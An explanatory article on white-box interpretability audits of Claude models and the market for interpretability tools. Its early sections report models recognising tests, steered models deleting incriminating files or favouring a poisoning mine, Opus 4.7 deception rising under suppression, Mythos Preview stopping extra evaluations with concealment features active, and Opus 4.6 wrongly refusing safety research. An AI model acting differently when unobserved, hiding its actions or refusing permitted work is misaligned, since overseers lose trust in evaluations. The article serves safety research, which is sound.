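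A model that recognises when it is being tested may look safer than it will be in use, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5, and suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles.

### The steps of a white-box review

A review of this kind can follow four steps:

1. The reviewers collect transcripts in which the model could have misbehaved or did something odd.
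2. They look for features that are unusually active in these transcripts, or that have become more active during training.
3. They steer the model away from those features and run the same situations again.
4. They count how often the model misbehaves, and compare this with the unsteered model and with the model steered in random directions.

The second step shows only a correlation. A feature for fictional content may be active because the emails in a honeypot are invented, while the model's decision depends on something else. Steering tests whether the feature affects the decision. If steering doesn't change the behaviour, the feature may be irrelevant, or the steering may have been too weak.

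### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed during training

Anthropic says its work on Sonnet 4.5 was, to its knowledge, the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a snapshot saved early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased most on the honeypots. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and AI safety also rose sharply on one or more of the misalignment tests. The researchers measured only the honeypot prompts, not the replies, so the model's remarks about a test couldn't have caused the increases. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents, so the increase wasn't a general drift.

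Some features became less active, including one for "mystical" and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment had actually improved.

The researchers also used a technique from Goodfire that exaggerates the difference between two models. It works on logits, which here are the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

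amplified = final + α·(final − earlier)

Suppose the earlier model gives the word "test" a logit of 1 and the final model gives it 3, while both give "task" a logit of 4. If these are the only two options, the probability of "test" is 5% in the earlier model and 27% in the final one. With α = 1, the amplified logit for "test" is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5, while the logit for "task" stays at 4, so the probability of "test" rises to 73%. Amplification can therefore make a tendency common even if it was too rare to show up in a few hundred samples.

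Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made the model mention tests more often, and earlier in its replies. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 didn't remark on the artificial set-up, but the amplified version did. This suggests that some of the suspicion was already present in Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't express it.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

To find out whether this suspicion affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the final model away from 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had increased in training. The other four came from pairs of opposing statements. For one pair, the researchers took the model's activations at the end of a sentence saying that the assistant is undergoing testing, and subtracted its activations at the end of one saying that it is having a conversation with a user:

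v = x_testing − x_conversation

They then subtracted a multiple of the vector from the activations at every token. They chose the multiple by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that left the text coherent. A classifier removed nonsensical replies.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, suspicion suppressed | Misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 |
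|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but only some made it misbehave. The worst vector undid 8 or 9 points of the 11-point improvement over Sonnet 4 there. On research sabotage, suppression undid only a few points of a more than 40-point improvement. Recognising tests might therefore explain most of the improvement on the honeypots but little of it on research sabotage.

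Suppressing the suspicion of being tested had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which then sometimes misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

### One honeypot in detail

In one scenario, the model plays an AI assistant that has been passing a company's private techniques to students. It reads emails that reveal an upcoming compliance scan that could expose what it has done. Planned maintenance will let it delete the files without leaving a record.

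The unsteered model refused to delete anything, promised to be open about the situation, and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

This is some evidence that an unspoken suspicion had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without writing any reasoning about the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios. The steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or it may have damaged the model's ability to reason.

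The researchers repeated the experiment with weaker steering and longer conversations, in which another AI model set up each of 50 scenarios and played the other parts. Suppressing either "fake or suspicious content" or a vector for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model ran a mine whose waste was poisoning villagers, and it kept putting production first after a clinic reported 47 patients.

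The unsteered model had called the mining scenario a test and refused to take part. That refusal doesn't show what it would do if it believed the mine was real, so the two models' responses can't be compared as a good decision and a bad one. Across these conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. It never scored worse overall than the unsteered Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

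### What the random directions rule out

Any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly. To check this, Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 with ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE features. The random features reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots.

If all ten ran on all 100 prompts, that makes 1,000 trials. If random steering caused misbehaviour in 1% of trials, independently, the probability of seeing none would be:

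0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

The trials reuse the same prompts, so they aren't really independent. Still, simple damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for an SAE feature that caused misbehaviour on many prompts. The experiment shows very little about a vector that caused misbehaviour on one prompt in 100.

The random SAE features are a less suitable control for the four vectors from paired statements, because the researchers multiplied those vectors by a shared number instead of scaling them to a standard length. Suppose they scaled every SAE feature, random or not, to a length of 25. A paired vector of length 8, multiplied by 5, would have a length of 40 and disturb the model more than any of the random features. One of these four vectors led the model to delete the files, so a fairer control for it would use random vectors of the same length.

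A vector can also change more than intended. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its vectors might combine recognising tests with behaving ethically, in which case removing the model's recognition of tests would also remove its ethical behaviour. It considers this unlikely because the paired statements don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics.

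The "fake or suspicious content" feature is harder to interpret because it makes the model more likely to write "fraud" as well as "fake" and "suspicious". Many of the scenarios involve fraud or a cover-up, so removing the feature might stop the model from detecting the wrongdoing as well as the test. The model could then misbehave more even if it had never detected the test.

In later work on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers built vectors for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters with different feelings. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card's methods, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. A vector that removes suspicion might also make the model more cheerful, which could itself increase destructive actions, and a comparison with random features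 wouldn't reveal this. A better comparison would include vectors that change the model's mood or general caution without changing whether it recognises a test.

A developer could also test the method on a model deliberately trained to misbehave only when it classifies its situation as real use. If suppression failed to bring out the known misbehaviour, finding no misbehaviour in a new model would be weak evidence that it is safe.

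### Whether the features matter without steering

Steering shows what happens when researchers suppress a feature, but it doesn't measure how much the feature affects ordinary decisions. To estimate this, Anthropic ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times on the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. It used that snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that there were too few transcripts without such mentions to study.

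Among the transcripts that didn't mention a test, the four features that had increased in training distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when the researchers measured their activity on the prompts alone. The features therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another. This also limits what can be learned from a single transcript, since a model can behave well when the features are inactive or badly when they are active.

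### Checking a refusal by Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic continued these experiments on later models. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card includes another suppression test and a search for features that were active when the model left out concerning information.

For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. It had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check real requests. Mowshowitz comments in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, that it shouldn't be too hard to find out which is right.

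Reviewers could repeat the suppression on records of real misuse attempts. If the model became more cooperative with those too, the representation would also be helping it refuse misuse in real use, and the ordinary test scores would be a fairer guide. If the representation were absent from real attempts, the scores would probably be too favourable.

Anthropic also used features to investigate why Opus 4.6 had refused to help with an AI safety research task. The stated reason, that the work would undermine safety evaluations, made little sense, so Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was hiding its real reason.

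Features for harmful requests and deceptive actions became active on the user's message, before the model began its reply. The researchers also used an "activation oracle", a tool that describes a model's activations in words. One of its descriptions was "Dialogue structure with harmful request requiring refusal". They found no features for concealment or false excuses active during the odd explanation beyond those the user's message had already activated. They concluded that the model had really mistaken the task for a harmful one.

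The active features are stronger evidence than the apparent absence of others, because they fit a simple mistake and appeared at the right moment. The SAE might have no feature for this kind of excuse, or the researchers might not have recognised it. The exception for features that were already active also leaves a gap, because a model could use the same feature to represent a deceptive request and its own deceptive reply.

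The card for Opus 4.5 has a section on a related problem, the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents the two in similar ways, an active deception feature may only mean that the model is playing a character.

### Claude Mythos Preview and unspoken suspicion

The review of Claude Mythos Preview covered more of the model's training. Anthropic monitored the model's activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, so its researchers could look for warning signs in far more text than people could read.

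*White-Box Interpretability* explains that the researchers calculated which features most influenced the model's output. The features they studied had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Some of these relate to how early versions of the model behaved. In one incident, someone asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped others as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the interpretability tools found features related to concealment and manipulation during such behaviour.

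These findings can help a developer tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. An agent that makes mistakes may need clearer instructions or better tools, while one that represents its action as forbidden and continues needs different training. Anthropic drew this distinction more directly for Claude Mythos 5. The company's analyses indicated that the model was aware some reckless actions were wrong while taking them. But a feature for wrongdoing might be active only because the transcript is about a forbidden action, much as Goodfire's reward-hacking signal may respond to the topic of cheating.

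Anthropic also estimated how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. It found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of the card.

The meaning of that figure depends on the error rates of the method behind it. Suppose the method detects 80% of the transcripts in which the model suspects a test, but wrongly flags 20% of the others. The true share would then be:

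(0.29 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 15%

With a false positive rate of 5% instead, it would be 32%. Researchers can measure these rates on transcripts where the model writes that it suspects a test, but suspicion it doesn't write down may look different in the activations.

### The record since Mythos Preview

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were less reassuring. The model mentioned an evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts in the basic behavioural audit, but that low rate would have been misleading on its own. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, according to the technology site allthings.how.

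*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise that they are being tested. It also objects that most of the models judging the transcripts belong to the same family as the model under review, so they may share its blind spots. The critique argues that Anthropic states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

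Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. As with an accurate probe, the presence of this information in the representations doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its actions.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. For Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. These judgements combine many kinds of evidence, so they don't show how much the white-box results contributed.

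Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) relies mainly on a behavioural test, the automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. It describes the audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 got the best score so far. The score may reflect better alignment, but a model could also score higher because it had become better at recognising the scenarios as simulated, so it would be useful to repeat the suppression test on this audit.

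### Effects on release decisions

The white-box results on Sonnet 4.5 mainly affected how much Anthropic trusted its own tests. Anthropic says it based the level of safeguards for the release on tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. It concluded from the white-box work that behavioural tests need to be more realistic, and it recommended making white-box audits standard in safety evaluations before release.

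Interpretability researchers had a more direct role with Mythos Preview. According to the wiki summary, Anthropic kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. Interpretability was therefore part of a process that could delay a model's use, but the other checks included attempts to make the model steal its own weights and a replay of a week of real coding requests.

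Anthropic then decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public at first. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* attributes the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, not to anything in its activations.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 despite a worrying white-box result. The company noted that the increase in deception needed more work, and it had not fully resolved the question by the release, allthings.how reports. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. The model commented that the company had put the assessment together under time pressure and that questions about evaluation awareness remained open.

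Anthropic made the clearest change to its risk rating with Fable 5.1. It raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave. So far, white-box evidence has served more as a check on other tests than as a reason to block a release.

### Other developers and outside evaluators

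Anthropic's system cards don't show how common these reviews are at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a developer may study activations without publishing the results. For example, Google DeepMind was running probes on live Gemini traffic but didn't mention them in its February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To judge whether a developer has done a comparable review, a reader would need to know which activations it examined, what happened when it changed them, and what controls it used.

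Outside evaluators could make Anthropic's results more credible, but much of their published work concerns other questions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It ran five capability tasks through an API over ten business days. METR states that its summary doesn't try to assess the model's alignment. METR was not paid and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR also contributed a capabilities report to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November.

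Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested Sonnet 4.5. The institute found that, when asked directly, the model was not especially good at recognising evaluations compared with earlier models. Anthropic uses this result to interpret its own results, and suggests that the model could recognise tests from early in post-training and that later training made it take more notice of them.

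An ordinary API returns text, so an evaluator with only API access can't repeat a suppression test. Developers could solve this without handing over a model's weights. The evaluator could choose the scenarios, vectors and random controls in advance, and the developer's engineers could run the experiment and return all the transcripts, including the garbled ones. This would make it harder for a developer to pick a steering strength or a set of features after seeing which gave the most reassuring result.

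## Checking whether customers chose these tools over alternatives

Anthropic built most of the tools it uses to review its models, so its decision to use them is weak evidence that another company would pay for them. It would be much better evidence if a customer compared a tool with cheaper ones, bought it and later renewed the contract. Announcements often don't make clear whether an organisation bought the product, because a vendor may also list it as a customer or partner if it tried a preview, joined a research project or invested in the vendor.

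### Six questions about a claim of adoption

1. Who decided to use the tool? The answer should be a named company, and ideally a named manager who had to live with the result.
2. Did the same people build it? A team tends to favour its own tool. On the other hand, a company that runs its own tool at its own expense has a reason to drop it when something cheaper works.
3. Which alternatives did anyone test? They should include the cheapest method likely to work, which is often a small fine-tuned classifier.
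4. Who ran the comparison? The best answer is a buyer who used its own data, which the vendor had not seen, and who set the pass mark in advance.
5. Is the tool live? A product on offer or a shadow deployment doesn't count.
6. Did the company keep it? Vendors announce launches more readily than withdrawals, so the evidence should date from at least several months after the launch.

Whether a company compared a tool with alternatives and whether it uses the tool are separate questions that need separate evidence. A company can choose a tool after a careful trial and never use it, or use one for years without comparing it with anything.

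In its customer story about the Rakuten project, Goodfire claims "best-in-class recall" and large savings over prompted judges. It leaves out DeBERTa, the small fine-tuned model that matched or beat the SAE probes in Goodfire's own research post. Someone who read only the customer story would think the main alternative was an expensive language model.

The table applies the six questions to the deployments described so far. "Not disclosed" marks answers that the companies have not made public.

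| Case | Who decided | Did they build it? | Alternatives tested | Who compared them | Live? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten's personal-data filter | Rakuten | Jointly with Goodfire | Other probes, fine-tuned DeBERTa, prompted judges | Joint Goodfire and Rakuten team | Yes, according to Goodfire | Running in February 2026; not disclosed since |
| Claude, weapons | Anthropic | Yes | Fine-tuned classifiers | Anthropic | Shadow deployment; live use of the probe not disclosed | Not disclosed |
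| Claude, cyber misuse | Anthropic | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Probes in use in February and September 2026 |
| Gemini, cyber misuse | Google | Yes | Prompted Gemini models, other probes | Google DeepMind | Yes, but which probes is not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Baseten monitors | Customers not disclosed | No, Goodfire did | A costlier monitor, probably a language model | Goodfire | On offer; customer use not disclosed | Not disclosed |
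| Ember steering | Haize Labs; others not disclosed | No, Goodfire did | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Used in testing; use in a live service not disclosed | No, Goodfire deprecated the API |
| Pre-release reviews | Anthropic | Mostly; one technique came from Goodfire | Behavioural tests, run alongside | Anthropic | Yes, as one part of its reviews | Yes, on several later models |

Rakuten comes closest to an ordinary customer because it is a separate company with a practical need, and someone tested a cheap alternative. But Goodfire calls the work a "research partnership", and staff from both companies developed and tested the methods together. Neither company has published what Rakuten paid, so it is hard to tell whether Rakuten bought a detector or took part in research that produced one.

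Claude has two rows because Anthropic published its comparison for weapons requests, while the clearest evidence of live blocking is for cyber misuse. Anthropic has not published a similar comparison for cyber misuse, though the weapons results plausibly persuaded it to use the same design there.

In-house decisions like these are still some evidence of the tools' value. Anthropic and Google already had language models that could do the screening, and each pays for its own computation, so neither would have had much reason to add probes if they saved nothing. Their choices are less relevant to a company that can't access its main model's activations or has no researchers to train and maintain a probe.

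None of the seven rows shows an outside customer that ran its own comparison, bought the tool and later reported keeping it. Customers rarely publish this information about any software, so the lack of such reports doesn't mean that the tools failed. A prospective buyer can ask the vendor for a reference customer, then ask that customer whether it compared alternatives and whether it still uses the tool.

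### Investors are not customers

Goodfire has disclosed more about its investors than about its customers. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) gives a smaller sum in its headline, but the article itself reports $150 million. The investment firm B Capital led the round. Goodfire had earlier reported $59 million in funding, so its total would be about $209 million.

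Anthropic acquired its stake in Goodfire in the previous round, in April 2025, when it contributed $1 million of the $50 million raised. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives these details in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Goodfire does not name Anthropic among the investors in the February 2026 round, although its list ends with "and others".

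According to SVDaily, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire by calling mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable and steerable. That is a reason to fund research, but it doesn't show that Anthropic uses Goodfire's products. Anthropic built Claude's probes itself.

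The same caution applies to the other investors. Yan-David Erlich, a partner at B Capital, used to help run Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine-learning experiments. He told SVDaily that he had watched thousands of teams there who could monitor their models but couldn't understand why they behaved as they did. His experience makes his forecast of demand worth hearing, but it is still a forecast, and he profits if others believe it. Salesforce Ventures' investment doesn't show that Salesforce uses Goodfire's tools on its own AI agents.

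Mayo Clinic, which works with Goodfire on genomic medicine, has a financial interest in the technology, as Goodfire discloses at the end of its announcement. Praise from a partner with a financial interest deserves less weight than praise from a customer without one.

Goodfire does not appear to have published its revenue. At its reported prices, earning $12.5 million a year, or 1% of its valuation, would take about 1,040 enterprise seats on its Silico platform at $1,000 per seat per month, or about a dozen projects at $1 million each. Its actual revenue may be well above or below that. Investors may know which, but outsiders can't tell from the valuation.

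### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

According to IT之家's fuller account of that report, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it under another commercial arrangement. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The two sides did not reach a deal, because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

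These details come from unnamed people who knew about the talks, not from a statement by either company. Even if they are accurate, offering to buy a company is different from buying its product. OpenAI may have wanted the staff or the research more than the existing tools. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

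Both companies have announced the programme that followed, which OpenAI introduced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In it, Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards as outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's part in full. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. They will monitor training runs, look for the causes of unwanted behaviour and try to improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them.

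Goodfire's statement is largely consistent with this. It promises "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) identifies as the vaguest of the four descriptions. IT之家 reports, citing the same announcement, that the access includes internal signals from training. The work will focus on "model forensics", studying a model's computation to find problems that ordinary monitoring might miss.

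The oversight under the agreement has drawn criticism. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

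To work as an audit, Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI would need terms like Apollo Research's. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI, and thezvi says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

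Contract work would be stronger evidence of adoption than an audit, though, because it would mean that a leading developer with its own interpretability researchers had decided to pay for outside tools. But neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI pays Goodfire or tried other methods first. The programme is a pilot, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI will keep the tools. OpenAI also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to how well the tools work. It says that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a company under political pressure after the summer's incidents.

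### Does a useful probe vindicate interpretability?

Even if a company chose a probe after a fair comparison, researchers would disagree about what that showed. Some regard a working probe as a success for interpretability research, while others regard it as an ordinary classifier with an unusual input.

In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (July 2025), Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, defends the research programme. He argues that researchers have already found meaningful structure in models' activations, and have also found circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out a step of the computation. He believes this knowledge can turn AI development into a form of engineering.

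Probes give this view some support. A linear probe works only if the model's activations are already arranged so that a weighted sum can separate, say, a cyberattack from a request to fix a login page. Nobody designed them to be arranged that way, and they might not have been. The same kind of structure makes it possible to steer the model, which a classifier that reads only text can't do.

Supporters of Ho's view can also cite a result for which no labels existed. Goodfire says it studied a model built by the biotechnology company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. According to SVDaily, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a large AI model. If the finding holds up, it supports Ho's view better than a misuse probe does, because someone has to specify what an ordinary classifier should look for.

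On the opposing view, an engineer needs to understand very little to build a probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio were training linear classifiers on the layers of image models in 2016, long before anyone sold interpretability software. A probe may also score well while relying on the word "emergency" or on question marks, as some did in earlier studies.

Anthropic tested two kinds of misuse detector, a linear probe and a copy of its model's last layer retrained for the same task. Retraining a layer is fine-tuning, and the probe does much the same job with fewer weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve designed probes that performed as well as the researchers' own, without using any theory of how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

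Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards a practical version of this view. The team cut back its SAE research in March 2025. That December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other members went further, announcing in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They would instead choose problems that matter for AI safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods first, including prompting and probes.

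Nanda and his colleagues see value in studying model internals. One of their main examples is Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic learned something useful about the model without fully explaining how it recognises a test. On this view, it hardly matters whether a probe counts as mechanistic interpretability, as long as it outperforms the alternatives on a problem worth solving.

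Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, responded a few days later by defending the more ambitious goal. He argued that understanding a model's mechanism can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as whether the model is cooperating sincerely or scheming against its developers. That is a good argument for continuing the research, but it also implies that a probe's commercial success is weak evidence for the programme, since a probe doesn't explain the mechanism.

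Ho compares AI today to steam engines before thermodynamics, the science that explains them. The analogy supports his case for research, because thermodynamics later helped engineers build better engines. But people had bought and run steam engines for more than a century without it. By the same reasoning, a company that buys a probe has shown that activations contain useful information it can read cheaply, but not that anyone understands how the model uses that information.

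Anthropic's suppression tests are better evidence for Ho's side than any of the live probes, because they measure whether a representation affects what the model does. A closer test would give two teams the same labelled data and let only one of them also study the model's mechanisms. If that team's detector held up better against new attacks, understanding the mechanisms would have had some practical value.

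### Cammarata's case for legible neurons

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, revived the ambitious programme. It challenges the reason many researchers turned to SAEs, which was that individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together.

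Cammarata helped propose that explanation and now thinks the field misread the evidence. When he looked again at the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron, he decided within seconds that it detects a V shape, according to extracts quoted by thezvi. He counts more than a hundred neurons in the same model that each detect a pose shared by different kinds of object.

He calls the main cause of the confusion "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and then takes on related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw only the first and last of these might conclude that the neuron mixed two unrelated things.

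Cammarata finds one main job in roughly 90% of cases in Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million cases when each neuron counts twice, so between 65,000 and 130,000 cases would remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

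The most enthusiastic reactions that thezvi quotes come from OpenAI employees. Dean Ball wrote that the day might be among the most important in the history of deep learning, and a colleague who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in science. OpenAI had reportedly been in talks to buy Goodfire in the preceding months, which makes their praise less independent, though not necessarily insincere. The AI researcher Evžen Wybitul observed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists such as Gao thought the work was merely fine.

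Gao's cool response is notable because he shares Cammarata's ambition. Thezvi warns that the 90% isn't comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%, so interpretability hasn't improved by that much. Cammarata's method is also risky because, with enough effort, a person can find a theme in almost any set of examples, whether or not the neuron detects it. A fair test would use each description to predict the neuron's activity on new examples. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, should respond to other V-shaped objects and ignore a cat whose pose lacks that shape.

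The essay offers little support for the kind of probe companies now use. Cammarata argues that "deception" is only a useful starting point, because the behaviour probably depends on smaller parts that a researcher has to examine one by one. He thinks it may be easier to map the whole network first and then measure the relevant part than to extract a vague concept from neurons nobody understands. A deception probe skips the mapping and goes straight from labelled examples to a score.

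Goodfire's work at OpenAI could test the two approaches in practice. If a map of the neurons helped its researchers find and fix a fault that both a text monitor and an ordinary probe had missed, that would support Cammarata's view in a way that sales of probes can't.
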